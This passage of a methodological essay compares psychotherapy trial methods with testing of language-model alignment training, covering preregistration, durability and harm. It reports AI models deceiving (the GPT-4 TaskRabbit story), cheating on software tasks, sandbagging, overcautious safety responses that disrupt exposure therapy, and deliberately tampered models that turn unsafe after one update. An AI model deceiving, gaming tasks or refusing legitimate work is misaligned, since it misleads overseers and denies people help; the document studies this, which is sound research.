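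Disclosure is less demanding for researchers. Journals already expect them to declare payments from drug companies. Therapy researchers can have financial interests too, and *Improving the methodological quality of randomized clinical trials assessing psychotherapy*, a 2022 set of recommendations, lists income from training courses, books and manuals. The Mental Elf also calls for journals to be stricter about reporting allegiance. It points out that a leading advocate of common factors, who attributes differences between therapies to allegiance, has a strong allegiance to his own approach. A declaration gives readers a reason to be careful, but it doesn't fix a trial in which one group of therapists had less training.

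Preregistration means publishing a trial's plan, including its primary outcome, before the first patient enters. The best evidence that it helps comes from drug trials. Among 105 antidepressant trials that de Vries's team examined, every negative trial that remained unpublished had ended before 2004. As pressure to register grew, the companies published all 25 of the later trials, nine of which were negative. Across medicine, *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* compared 165 trials and found that those not registered in advance tended to report larger effects, although the confidence interval just included no difference. *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research* found that preregistered psychology studies also report much smaller effects than others do, with a median correlation of 0.16 in the preregistered studies. Careful researchers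 may be more likely to register, so registration itself may not explain all of these differences.

Registering a trial takes an hour or two, but many psychologists have done it badly or not at all. Azar, Riehm and colleagues (2015), in *Transparency of Outcome Reporting and Trial Registration of Randomized Controlled Trials*, checked 70 trials that a leading clinical psychology journal published in 2013 and 2014. Researchers had registered 39 of them, but only two registrations were filed before recruitment and named a single primary outcome and when to measure it. One of those two trials then reported a different outcome. The problem is widespread in medicine too. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, a November 2026 review, cites an analysis of 27 studies in which the median rate of mismatch between planned and published primary outcomes was 31%.

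Registration works only if somebody compares the plan with the paper. A registered report has this check built in, because the journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish before anyone knows the results. This early commitment also removes much of the temptation to exaggerate the findings.

Independent replication tests whether a result depends on the people who produced it. Leichsenring's team cites a large project in which 36% to 47% of psychology findings replicated, depending on the criterion. The most relevant evidence for therapy is Dragioti's finding that treatments did best when their developers also trained or supervised the therapists. Developers may teach their own methods better than others do, in which case the benefit is real, but a clinic without access to the developer still shouldn't expect all of it.

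### Who tests alignment interventions

When a paper proposes a new way to train a model, the new method would automatically get the top allegiance score because the paper's authors developed it, while the older method they compare it with might well get a 0. Li's comparison of 19 DPO variants did not confirm the improvements that their inventors tend to report. It could have missed modest gains, but it suggests that the inventors' own tests are too favourable.

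Unpublished failures are also harder to find. An abandoned therapy trial leaves a grant record, which is how Driessen's team found the missing 13, but a failed training run may leave no trace outside the company. Suppose the developer who wants her model to correct users' errors tries 20 versions of her training data, none of which helps. If she tests each version separately at the usual 5% threshold, she has a 64% chance of at least one apparent success. If she reports only that success, readers can't tell that she tried 19 other versions.

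Ordinary preregistration would not prevent this. A psychologist can't secretly run a two-year trial before registering it, but the developer can finish an experiment in days, see the result and then file a plan that predicts it. She could make her registration credible by training new models after she files it, with seeds she hasn't used, and testing them on prompts that somebody else writes. She should also say how many versions she tried first.

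### The dispute over research on scheming

Allegiance can also make models look worse than they are. In July 2025, Summerfield and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute criticised research on scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people did not intend. They compared it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and many researchers took such stories as proof that the teaching had worked. Herbert Terrace, who had hoped for similar success with a chimpanzee called Nim, recorded and counted the chimpanzee's signs and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

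Summerfield's team sees the same reliance on anecdote in a well-known story about GPT-4. OpenAI's 2023 safety report describes how GPT-4 tried to hire a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model, which couldn't do so itself.

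Summerfield's team also objects to missing or inadequate controls. In a study of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, researchers told models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and the models did. This shows that models can follow such an instruction, but not that they would underperform without one. In another study, models used a hint to answer a question but mentioned the hint in their reasoning 20% to 30% of the time. Summerfield's team asks how often a model with nothing to hide would mention the hint, since without that baseline nobody can tell whether the rate is low.

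On allegiance, Summerfield's team argues that most of these papers come from a small, close-knit group of overlapping authors who think that AI more capable than people could arrive soon. None of the main studies the team discussed had yet passed formal peer review, as far as the team could tell. People who worry about rogue AI may be too quick to see it, and a company testing its own product has a reason to overlook it.

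Researchers who study scheming could make several replies. One well-documented case is enough to refute the claim that models never deceive anyone without being told to, and "Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure" presents its insider trading experiment only as an existence proof of this kind. The field also has high standards for releasing code and data, as Summerfield's team acknowledges, so a sceptic can rerun an experiment with a better control, which nobody could do with Washoe. Finally, a close community is a reason to look for bias, but it doesn't show how much bias there is. To measure that, someone could score the researchers' allegiance in each paper, as psychologists do, and check whether papers with higher scores report more misbehaviour from the same models.

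These replies work better for claims about what models can do than for claims about how often they do it. But even to show that a model can do something, researchers must establish that they have described its behaviour correctly, and for that they need the controls that Summerfield's team found missing.

### Tests by outsiders and rivals

Some recent work addresses part of the criticism. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's models. Anthropic reported that two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, did as well as or better than its own models overall. This result is more convincing than one that favoured Anthropic's own models would have been.

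Independent testers provide another check. METR, which found that GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on software tasks, has no model of its own to sell.

Rivals and outsiders usually test finished products, which differ in many ways, so their tests can't show which alignment intervention made a model behave better. Showing that requires comparing two copies of the same model, one with the intervention and one without, and usually only the developer has both. An outsider could run this comparison if the developer provided access to both copies without saying which was which.

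Research on scheming was also becoming more rigorous by the time Summerfield and colleagues criticised it. They noted that more papers had control conditions and that some researchers had preregistered part of their analysis.

### Guidelines written for trials with people

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (May 2026) proposes 33 guidelines for AI trials that randomize people rather than models. For example, researchers might randomly assign some programmers to work with an AI assistant and others to work without one, then compare their code. The guidelines don't cover tests of a model on its own, but many would suit such tests with small changes.

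| Subject | What the guidelines ask for | Equivalent when testing a training method |
|---|---|---|
| Preregistration | A public plan, with every departure from it explained | The same, with new seeds and prompts after registration |
| Scoring | Identical criteria for both groups, fixed in advance | One scoring rule and one version of the judge model for both copies |
| Interface | A control screen that looks the same but has no AI features | The same prompts, tools and length limits for both copies |
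| Harms | The same checks for harm in both groups | The same safety tests on both copies, including tests of behaviour the method wasn't meant to change |
| Sharing | Data, materials and code, with a record of versions | Prompts, answers, code and a list of all runs, including failures |
| Participants | Checks of attention, effort and experience with AI | None |

Under the guidelines, graders should also be blinded, and researchers should claim a new effect only if the p-value is below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05. According to the formula for sample size, the developer would need about 70% more training runs per arm at that threshold to keep an 80% chance of detecting the same difference. That seems reasonable for a claim that other companies will act on, but excessive for deciding which of two ideas to try next.

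How strongly researchers state a conclusion should depend on how far others can check it. The guidelines distinguish four levels: researchers can disclose what they did, share the materials, have an independent party verify them, or have others repeat the work. Repeating the work can mean rerunning the same analysis, analysing the same data differently or collecting new data, and a finding that passes one of these tests may well fail another. In one large project in the social and behavioural sciences, 74% of reanalyses reached the original conclusion, but only 34% closely matched the original numbers.

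A company that won't release its model's weights can't fully share its materials, so it would have to rely more on verification. An auditor could work inside the company, retrain a few of the models from the recorded seeds and check the list of runs against the company's computing records. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines makes studies more reliable, a limitation stated in the proposal.

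## Testing whether the change lasts

A trial can show that patients were better when treatment ended, but they may not stay better. *Durability of treatment effects following internet‐delivered cognitive behavioural therapy* cites estimates that between 18.5% and 46.5% of patients relapse within two years of CBT for depression. To find out whether improvement lasts, researchers need a follow-up, in which they assess the same patients again months or years after treatment.

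Even reviews concerned with long illnesses often lack long-term results. *Long-term outcomes of trials* (McPherson and Hengartner, 2019) criticised a review, done for Britain's national depression guideline, for using only results from the end of treatment, after about ten weeks on average, even though some of the trials covered patients who had been depressed for years. The reviewers said that too few trials had long-term data.

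### How a waiting-list trial loses its comparison

People on a waiting list usually get treated as soon as the first group finishes, so no untreated group is left at follow-up. *How evidence-based is an 'evidence-based parenting program'?* reviewed 33 studies of a parenting programme called Triple P. In 26 of them, the control parents could start the programme right after the first group's final assessment. Only five of the 33 allowed any later comparison between the groups.

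*A waitlist-controlled trial of group cognitive behavioural therapy for depression and anxiety*, which studied patients with Parkinson's disease, had this problem. For ethical reasons the control patients waited only eight weeks for treatment, so the six-month results came from 11 treated patients, with no untreated group for comparison. Any lasting improvement might have happened without the therapy. The therapy might also have helped patients who got worse, because Parkinson's is progressive and they could have declined faster without treatment. The design is still common, and *Efficacy of a psychotherapeutic group intervention for patients with Post-COVID-19 condition*, a 2026 trial, also treated its control patients before the follow-up.

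Researchers can keep their comparison by using usual care or another therapy as the control. Fischer, Furchtlehner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Term Effects of Positive Psychotherapy Compared to Cognitive Behavior Therapy*, followed patients for 18 months and found that improvements in depression lasted better after positive psychotherapy, which builds on patients' strengths, than after cognitive behavior therapy. *Effectiveness of Psychological Therapy for Treatment-Resistant Depression in Adults* reports a trial that added long-term psychoanalytic therapy to usual care. By patients' own ratings, the therapy's advantage grew from 0.42 standard deviations at the end of treatment to 0.73 two years later. But clinicians' ratings showed no significant difference at any point, so it isn't clear how much of the growth was real.

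### Cognitive therapy and the return of depression

The best-known follow-up of this kind is *Prevention of Relapse Following Cognitive Therapy vs Medications* (Hollon, DeRubeis and colleagues, 2005), which randomly assigned 60 people with moderate to severe depression to 16 weeks of cognitive therapy and 120 to antidepressants. Nearly the same share of each group responded, 35 of the therapy patients and 69 of the medication patients. Patients counted as responders only if their depression scores were low at more than one assessment, which excluded most of those who scored low only because they were having a good day.

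The therapy patients then stopped treatment, apart from a few optional sessions. The researchers randomly divided the medication patients again, so that one group kept taking their drugs and the other gradually switched to identical-looking placebo pills. Patients, psychiatrists and raters did not know who was taking the placebo. A relapse meant depression had returned for at least two weeks.

| Treatment | Responders followed | Relapsed within a year | Responded and stayed well, out of everyone assigned |
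|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive therapy, then stopped | 35 | 30.8% | 37.3% |
| Medication, continued | 34 | 47.2% | 26.9% |
| Medication, replaced by placebo | 35 | 76.2% | 16.4% |

Former therapy patients relapsed significantly less often than patients who had come off medication. They also relapsed less often than patients who stayed on it, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.20). Four patients on continued medication relapsed after missing many doses, and allowing for this lowers that group's relapse rate to 42%.

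After a year, 40 patients were still well and under observation, and the researchers stopped all remaining treatment. In the second year, depression returned in 5 of the 20 former therapy patients and in 7 of the 14 who had spent the first year on medication. Psychiatrists call this a recurrence, a new episode after full recovery, whereas a relapse is the return of the old episode.

Therapy seems to have left patients with some protection, perhaps because they had learned to question their gloomy thoughts without a therapist. Hollon (2020) raised another possibility in *Is Cognitive Therapy Enduring or Antidepressant Medications Iatrogenic?* Medication might suppress symptoms while prolonging the underlying episode, so that depression returns when the pills stop. Therapy would then look protective only because medication did harm. The 2005 trial can't settle this because it didn't follow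 anyone who had recovered without either treatment. The 60 patients who took a placebo from the start left the comparison after eight weeks.

Comparing responders also has a weakness. Medication patients were randomly assigned to stay on their drugs or come off them, so those two groups were alike on average. But people who respond to therapy may differ from people who respond to medication, even when the response rates are nearly equal.

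### Counting everyone who started

Following only the patients who improved can make the worse treatment look better. Suppose 100 patients start each of two treatments. Treatment A helps 60 of them, and 12 of those relapse. Treatment B helps 40, and 4 relapse. B has the lower relapse rate, 10% compared with 20%, but A leaves 48 people well and B only 36. B's relapse rate might be low because it helped only the patients with the mildest cases, who were the least likely to relapse.

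The last column of the table avoids this problem because it includes patients who never responded. The therapy group still does better than the placebo group, but its lead shrinks from 45 points to 21. This measure still leaves out people who recovered late, or who relapsed and then recovered again. Researchers can include them by following everyone they randomized and reporting how many are well at each follow-up.

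People who leave a study are harder to count. In the first year, Hollon and colleagues lost 3 patients from the therapy group, 5 from continued medication and 8 from the placebo group. They counted each of these patients up to the last contact and assumed that they would later have relapsed at the same rate as those who stayed. That assumption fails if people leave because they feel worse. If we instead count everyone not known to have finished the year well as a relapse, the relapse rates are 43%, 59% and 83%. The groups stay in the same order, so dropout probably doesn't explain the result.

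Longer studies lose more people. In *Metacognitive therapy versus cognitive–behavioral therapy in adults with generalized anxiety disorder*, Solem, Wells and colleagues (2021) tried to reach 60 patients nine years after a trial and found 39. Among those reached, 57% of the patients given metacognitive therapy, which works on beliefs about worrying, had recovered, compared with 38% of those given CBT. If both groups lost the same share of patients and none of the missing had recovered, the true recovery rates would be about 37% and 25%.

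Some patients also find treatment elsewhere. Hollon and colleagues asked their patients not to do this during the first year, and only two did. In most long follow-ups people are free to seek other treatment, and those in the weaker arm may seek more of it. That narrows the difference in outcomes between the arms, so the better treatment's benefit looks less lasting than it was. Researchers therefore need to record what other treatment people got.

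Booster sessions complicate the result in the other direction. Former therapy patients could have up to three during the first year. Some spaced them out, while others saved them for a crisis. The first-year relapse rate therefore reflects therapy plus boosters, and only the second year, which had none, shows how patients did without treatment. Such extra help seems worthwhile. *Psychological interventions to prevent relapse in anxiety and depression* pooled 21 comparisons with 2,715 patients and found that psychological treatment aimed at preventing depressive relapse cut the risk by 24% compared with usual care.

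### What later reviews found

*Enduring effects of psychotherapy, antidepressants and their combination for depression* (Voderholzer, Barton and colleagues, 2024) covers 19 trials, with 1,154 patients in total, that continued for at least a year after treatment ended. The risk of relapse or recurrence after psychotherapy was 0.58 times the risk after medication (interval 0.38 to 0.89). The combination was also better than medication alone, but not significantly better than psychotherapy alone.

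The 2005 trial is not among the review's 19 trials, so the review adds support for its main finding, but that support is not fully independent. Only two of the individual trials found psychotherapy significantly better than medication, and Hollon was an author of both. One of his co-authors was Aaron Beck, who devised cognitive therapy. Most of the trials also gave too little information for the reviewers to judge their risk of bias, and patients could get any treatment they wanted during the follow-up.

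*The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression* summarizes an earlier meta-analysis by Imel and colleagues, in which psychotherapy's advantage over medication grew with the length of the follow-up. When therapy is compared with something other than medication, its benefits often fade. *Impacts of digital third-wave interventions for adults on wellbeing and mental health*, a 2026 review of online therapies, found that the effects on depression, anxiety and stress shrank after treatment and that the long-term estimates were small and imprecise.

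### What takes the place of time for a model

Patients change as the months pass, but a model with the same weights will get the same score a year later, apart from chance. A test of durability in a model should instead check whether the trained behaviour survives later training, long conversations, new tools and new kinds of task.

A model's weights change only with further training. So if a model behaves well in short chats and badly when it can send emails, the good behaviour didn't extend to email, and the training hasn't worn off. Similarly, a patient may be calm in the clinic and still panic on the bus. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning repaired misaligned models in chat but failed in situations that looked less like chat.

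A measure of failure in long conversations has to account for the number of chances to fail. Suppose a user keeps insisting on a false claim, and the developer's error-correcting model has a 2% chance of giving in at each turn. After 30 turns, it will have given in at least once in 45% of conversations, even though its resistance never weakened. If the chance instead rises from 2% in the early turns to 10% in the late ones, the conversation is weakening the model's resistance. The developer can plot the share of conversations in which the model has not yet given in at each turn, just as Hollon and colleagues plotted the share of patients who had not yet relapsed each month.

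Regression to the mean can also look like relapse if she retests only the messages where the model succeeded. If the model has a 70% chance of correcting each error, it will miss about 30% of those errors on the second test, even though nothing has changed. She should retest all 500 messages or write new ones.

### Harmless training can undo safety training

Later training is the best-studied threat to lasting change. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tested whether values last longer if a model learns them early. They added short first-person comments, based on a written set of principles, to about a tenth of the pretraining documents. Some models were trained on these comments throughout pretraining, some only near the end, and some at both stages. Two comparison models were trained without them. All the models had three billion parameters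 and then received the same fine-tuning, which included safety examples.

For the follow-up, the researchers trained every model on 60,000 samples of chemistry teaching material. The share of harmful requests that succeeded in one test rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model, and learning values early gave no clear protection. When the team repeated the chemistry training with 3,000 of the original safety examples mixed in, the success rate stayed at about 2% for every model.

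The models' values held up better. The team measured these with questions about the written principles and with moral dilemmas that the training had not covered. Chemistry training lowered every model's scores on both, but the models that had seen the comments from the start kept their lead. A developer should report both the scores and the lead, because a model can still outscore a control after becoming too unsafe to release.

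Mixing in safety data is more like staying on medication than having a booster session, because the treatment continues throughout the period of risk. It works, but it doesn't show that the effects of the original training last on their own. The experiment is also limited because the researchers had to change how they scored the values tests after chemistry training, when the models could no longer reliably answer with a single letter. They also haven't tested whether the benefits survive reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily.

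Brazilek and Tidmarsh found much less persistence. They trained two copies of a language model with eight billion parameters to show more concern for animals. One copy learned from invented documents, such as institutional reports that linked AI systems with compassion for animals, and the other from questions with compassionate answers. They then gave both copies ordinary instruction training unrelated to animals. The table gives scores on a 26-question test of reasoning about animal welfare.

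| Later training | Documents | Questions and answers | Lead of the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% | 36.4 points |
| 2,500 samples | 47.9% | 41.7% | 6.2 points |
| 5,000 samples | 52.2% | 51.7% | 0.5 points |

Between the last two rows, the score of the model trained on documents rose, but the other model's score rose by more, so the first model's lead almost vanished. Someone who tracked only the first model might have concluded that its compassion was recovering. A waiting-list trial would have missed the shrinking lead, because it would have had no comparison group by then.

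The comparison was uneven because the first copy was trained on 5.12 million tokens about compassion and the second on only 0.19 million. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also ran a fairer comparison, with a control model trained on similar documents about urban density. The animal-welfare model showed more compassion towards people than the control, both before and after instruction training. The type of later training may also matter. In another of their experiments, ordinary fine-tuning greatly reduced compassion scores, while reinforcement learning with AI feedback did not.

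### Why trained behaviour springs back

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a theory of how fine-tuning changes the share of answers that are aligned. In a simplified form, which assumes that good and bad answers begin with different words, the change after a small training step is proportional to

*p*(1 − *p*) × [driving force + rebound force]

driving force = Σ *q*(*a* − *b*)

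rebound force = (1 − *p*)Σ*b*² − *p*Σ*a*²

Here *p* is the model's current probability of giving an aligned answer. For each possible next word, *a* is its probability in the model's aligned answers, *b* its probability in the model's other answers, and *q* its probability in the new training data. The sums run over all words. The driving force depends on whether the new data looks more like the aligned answers or the others. The rebound force depends only on the model and pushes back against whatever the model now does most.

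The squared terms make the rebound stronger when a model's answers are all alike. Suppose *p* is 0.9 and bad answers can begin with any of ten equally likely words, so Σ*b*² is 0.1. If every good answer begins with the same word, Σ*a*² is 1 and the rebound force is −0.89. If good answers can also begin with any of ten equally likely words, the force is only −0.08. A model that has learned a single stock refusal should therefore lose it more easily than one that has learned to refuse in many ways.

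Huang and colleagues tested this by training models to refuse harmful requests, using four datasets that ranged from one fixed template to refusals in many styles. The models started out equally safe, but those trained on the narrower datasets lost their safety faster during later training, even when it consisted of ordinary instructions. The developer could make her own training more durable by varying the wording and style of its corrections.

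The theory also predicts that a model will relearn old behaviour faster than it first learned it. The team trained models towards a behaviour, trained them away from it until their scores were back near the starting point, and then repeated the first training. The longer the first round had lasted, the faster the models relearned. This suggests that a booster session could quickly restore good behaviour that has faded, but bad behaviour also returned quickly. After the researchers had repaired models with emergent misalignment, a few steps of bad training brought the misalignment back.

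The team repeated its experiments with three seeds but could not measure the two forces directly in models of this size. The results fit the theory without ruling out other explanations. The theory also covers only fine-tuning on example answers with limited data, so it may not apply to DPO or reinforcement learning.

### Why a test before an update can't guarantee the result

Two models that behave identically today can behave differently after the same training. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that no test of a model's answers, however long, can guarantee how the model will behave after an update.

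A toy model with two weights shows the idea. It multiplies its input by the first weight and then by the second. Weights of 1 and 1 give the same output as weights of 10 and 0.1 for every input, so nobody could tell the two versions apart by testing them. But in ordinary training, each weight changes in proportion to the other. Suppose an update subtracts 1% of the other weight from each. In the first version, both weights become 0.99, and the output falls by about 2%. In the second, the weight of 0.1 loses 1% of 10, which is 0.1, so both that weight and the output become zero.

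Large models have far more room for such hidden differences. To show this, the team trained models to behave well at first but badly after one more training step. In one test, a tampered version of a three-billion-parameter Llama model gave safe responses to 95% of harmful requests. After a single training step on 32 harmless examples, that fell to 9%, while the original model stayed at 97%.

The kind of update made a large difference. When the training step used school mathematics problems instead, the tampered model still gave safe responses to 92% of the requests. A developer who tried only a mathematics update would have wrongly concluded that the model was stable.

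The researchers built this weakness on purpose, and they don't claim that ordinary training often produces it. The untampered models changed little after one step, though the chemistry experiment shows that much longer harmless training can do serious damage. Tests before an update are still useful evidence about the model as it stands. Bakman and colleagues conclude that to certify its later behaviour, evaluators must examine the weights, the way the model will be updated, or its behaviour after an update. Only examining behaviour after an update resembles what Hollon and colleagues did. All of their patients had low depression scores when the follow-up began, so nobody could have predicted from those scores alone that one group would relapse more than twice as often as another.

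### When persistence is a problem

A lasting change in behaviour isn't always good. A company that trains teachers might want a model to play a pupil with a false belief, so that trainees can practise correcting it. A model that can't stop correcting errors couldn't play that pupil.

In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) studied whether businesses can get a model to follow the rules they set. They had two models decide whether to remove or allow 500 health claims and 500 social media posts, first with no policy and then with a looser or stricter one. When told to apply a stricter policy on health claims, a Llama model reversed only 10.2% of its earlier decisions to allow a claim. Fine-tuning raised that figure to 45.2%, but it lowered the reversal rate under a strict hate speech policy from 48.0% to 21.3%.

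These figures probably exaggerate the resistance. The researchers seem to have counted every decision to allow a post as a conflict with the stricter policy, but a strict policy still allows harmless posts. For the fine-tuned model and the strict hate speech policy, the published rates imply that 99 of the 127 posts in question were neither hateful nor offensive. The model reversed its decision on 5 of those and on 22 of the other 28, so it seems to have learned the policy fairly well.

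But some of the resistance was real. Under the looser hate speech policy, the Llama model without fine-tuning still removed about 183 posts. Only 150 posts in the sample were labelled as hate speech, so it must have removed at least 33 that the policy allowed. A test of durability should therefore include legitimate requests to change the behaviour, and score the model only on cases where the new rule requires a different answer.

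### A follow-up schedule

The developer saves her error-correcting model and the untouched copy and, from then on, makes every change to both. She also decides in advance what will count as a relapse, such as losing more than half of her model's 30-point lead. Her schedule might look like this:

| When | What both copies get | What she measures |
|---|---|---|
| End of training | Nothing new | Errors corrected in new messages |
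| Before release | Trial updates on several kinds of harmless data, such as chemistry, code and ordinary chat | Errors corrected after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 training steps |
| Before release | Conversations in which a user insists on a false claim for 50 turns | The turn at which the model first gives in |
| Before release | Legitimate requests to leave errors alone, such as playing a mistaken pupil | How often the model complies |
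| Before each new tool or kind of task | Simulated work that contains a user's error | Whether the model acts on the error, as well as whether it mentions it |
| After each real update | The same update | Errors corrected, the lead over the control, and the results of the other safety tests |
| With each new base model | The whole procedure again, on a new pair of copies | Whether the method still works |

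The trial updates are close together at first because behaviour can change quickly. Hollon and colleagues likewise saw their patients weekly for two weeks, every other week until the end of the second month, and monthly after that. If the developer plans to mix safety data into real updates, she should run the trial updates both with and without it to learn how much the model's behaviour depends on that data. If outsiders will be able to train the model, she could also add a trial update with harmful fine-tuning, since OpenAI's 2026 trial tested resistance to it.

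She needs new messages each time, because later training data may include the old ones. She should also check again whether the model responds to signs that it is being tested, since a new version may detect signs that the old one missed. Updating the control copy too roughly doubles the computation for each update. If a real update is too large to run twice, she can still report how often the updated model corrects errors, but she must estimate its lead over the control copy from the smaller trial updates.

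## Checking for harm and for results in ordinary use

A treatment can have a lasting benefit on average and still make some patients worse. Suppose 100 people finish a therapy. Eighty improve by 8 points on a depression scale, and the other 20 get worse by 7. The average improvement is 5 points, the same as if everyone had improved by 5. If a trial reports only the average, readers can't tell that 20 people got worse.

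### How often patients get worse

*No pain, no gain revisited* cites an estimate that 5% to 10% of adults in therapy trials end up worse than they started. Some of them would have got worse anyway, perhaps because they lost a job or were already declining, so the figure can't show how often therapy causes harm without a control group for comparison. *The effects of psychotherapies for depression on response, remission, reliable change*, which covers 228 trials, estimates that 5% of therapy patients and 12% to 13% of control patients get worse. *Safety of psychological interventions for adult post-traumatic stress disorder* (Hoppen, Lindemann and Morina, 2022) found that therapy patients were about a fifth as likely to get worse as patients in passive control groups, such as waiting lists.

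That is good evidence that therapy prevents more deterioration than it causes, but not that it harms nobody. If 12 patients in 100 would get worse without therapy and 5 do with it, therapy may have protected 7 people and harmed none, or protected 10 and harmed 3. An ordinary trial can't distinguish these possibilities, because nobody can see how the same patient would have done in the other arm.

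The deterioration rate also depends on how researchers count. *The effects of psychological treatments of depression in children and adolescents* reports that 6% of young therapy patients reliably deteriorated, compared with 13% of controls. The reliable change index ignores any worsening small enough to be noise, and *One in five, not one in 17, youth patients deteriorate during psychotherapy* argues that this misses most of the people who got worse. Its re-estimate starts from the published shares of therapy patients, 54% reliably better and 6% reliably worse. With each change measured in units of its typical random error, the threshold for reliable change is 1.96 in either direction. If the changes follow a bell curve, those two shares imply an average improvement of 2.23 and a standard deviation of 2.70. Removing the random error leaves a standard deviation of √(2.70² − 1), or 2.51, for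 the true changes. Zero true change is then 2.23 ÷ 2.51 = 0.89 standard deviations below the average, which means that 19% of patients got worse. The same calculation gives 36% for the control groups.

The 19% includes people who got only trivially worse. It also assumes that changes follow a bell curve, so it would be too high if many patients didn't change at all. Still, 6% is clearly too low as a count of everyone who got worse. Therapy does much better than the controls by either rule.

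All of this rests on trials in which researchers seldom looked for harm. In *Reporting of harms in randomized controlled trials of psychological interventions*, Jonsson, Alaie and colleagues (2014) reviewed 132 trials published in 2010. Only 28 of the reports indicated that researchers had monitored harm to individual patients, and only four described both the harmful events and the method for finding them. *Negative effects of psychotherapies for adult depression* (2018) found that 6% of trials comparing therapy for depression with a control condition reported a deterioration rate. Reporting may have improved since. *Adverse events in psychotherapy randomized controlled trials* found explicit reports of harm in 60% of 85 trials, but it drew the trials from published protocols, and researchers who publish a protocol are probably more careful than most.

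Symptom scores also miss some harms. Hoppen and colleagues cite one study in which about 93% of patients treated for obsessive-compulsive disorder reported at least one adverse event during therapy, and another in which about 5% of patients with common disorders reported lasting harm. The gap suggests that much of what patients dislike about therapy is temporary.

### Psychological debriefing

In the 1980s and 1990s, many hospitals and emergency services offered survivors a single debriefing session soon after a traumatic event, hoping to prevent post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). In the session, the survivor described what had happened and how it felt. *Why randomised controlled trials of psychological treatments are still essential* (Lilienfeld, McKay and Hollon, 2018) lists debriefing among the treatments that clinicians defended based on their experience until controlled studies found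 them useless or harmful.

Bisson and colleagues (1997) randomly assigned 133 burns patients to debriefing or no debriefing. Thirteen months later, 26% of the debriefed patients had PTSD, compared with 9% of the others. The debriefed group had, by chance, worse burns and more symptoms at the start, which may explain part of the difference. Mayou, Ehlers and Hobbs (2000) followed up a trial of road accident victims after three years and found that the debriefed group was doing worse. Among patients with strong early symptoms, those who were debriefed tended to stay ill, while the others tended to recover. A Cochrane review by Rose and colleagues (2002) found no evidence that single-session debriefing prevents PTSD.

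The clinicians' mistake was understandable. About three-quarters of the debriefed burns patients did not have PTSD a year later, so someone who saw only the debriefed patients could reasonably have thought that the sessions worked.

Distress during treatment isn't a reliable sign of harm either. Symptoms often get worse early in exposure therapy, which has patients face what they fear. Hoppen and colleagues report that this early worsening doesn't predict a worse outcome, so researchers who counted every bad week as harm would wrongly judge a useful treatment to be harmful.

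### Benign data that made a clean model worse

Alignment interventions can also do damage that average scores hide. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studied three remedies for emergent misalignment: diluting the bad examples with harmless ones, fine-tuning afterwards on good answers, and inoculation prompting. After any of the three, a model could do well in standard tests but still misbehave broadly when a prompt contained certain cues, such as reminders of the original training.

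In a follow-up experiment, a researcher tried the second remedy on a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. The researcher took a copy that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad medical advice, and fine-tuned it on 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. A clean copy fine-tuned on the same conversations served as a control. The table shows how often each model gave misaligned answers to 20 questions, excluding incoherent answers.

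| Model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Clean copy | 0% |
| Clean copy, then helpful conversations | 6.3% |
| Copy trained on bad medical advice | 59.6% |
| Copy trained on bad medical advice, then helpful conversations | 8.3% |

In the second row, the supposedly benign data produced nearly as much misbehaviour in a model that had never seen the bad advice. Without that row, the 8.3% would look like misalignment left over from the bad advice.

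The misbehaviour depended on one sentence that Qwen's software adds when a developer supplies no instructions. The sentence gives the model's name and maker, and the software had added it to all 10,000 training examples without the researcher noticing. In a larger test with 26 questions, the clean copy trained on helpful conversations gave misaligned answers 5.0% to 5.4% of the time with the sentence and 1.1% to 2.1% without it, across three seeds. The original clean model gave no misaligned answers with or without it. The repaired copy also gave fewer misaligned answers without the sentence, 2.5% on the 20 questions, but its rate rose to 5.8% with a prompt to act as a confident health adviser. That comparison used only about 400 answers per prompt.

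The effect of the line would not have shown up on standard questions. It made almost no difference on average across eight widely used questions about values and wishes, but it added 4.2 percentage points on 18 requests for practical advice, such as whether to keep driving with grinding brakes.

These effects are small, and three of the 26 questions account for almost half of the total. The researcher wrote the 18 practical questions, and a single judge model scored the answers. The line also made more answers incoherent, and counting those reduces its effect on the first seed from 2.9 points to 1.7. It is also unclear why the helpful conversations did damage. Some contained poor advice in their earlier turns, but the extra training may also have undone some of the model's safety training, as chemistry lessons did in the experiment by Minder and colleagues.

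### Safety training and exposure therapy

Safety training for language models may do harm when a task requires someone to stay distressed for a while. In prolonged exposure, a treatment for PTSD, the patient describes the traumatic memory in detail and keeps their attention on it, learning that the distress is bearable. A therapist who interrupts to say that everything is fine undermines the exercise. In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, Suhas BN, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models would interrupt.

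Researchers gave four models 250 scenes from invented exposure sessions. In one scene, a client relives a car crash, unable to move as horns blare. In the reference answer, the therapist only asks for a distress rating. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite told the client to feel their feet on the floor, said they were safe and mentioned the emergency services. In 49 cases, Gemini treated a memory as a live emergency. The models also did 146 exercises in which a CBT therapist challenges an unhelpful thought, and 29 further versions in which the client first mentions something distressing, such as thoughts of self-harm. Three judge models scored the answers.

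| Model | Exposure: acknowledged the distress | Exposure: suited the therapy | CBT with added distress: safety message added | CBT with added distress: exercise completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
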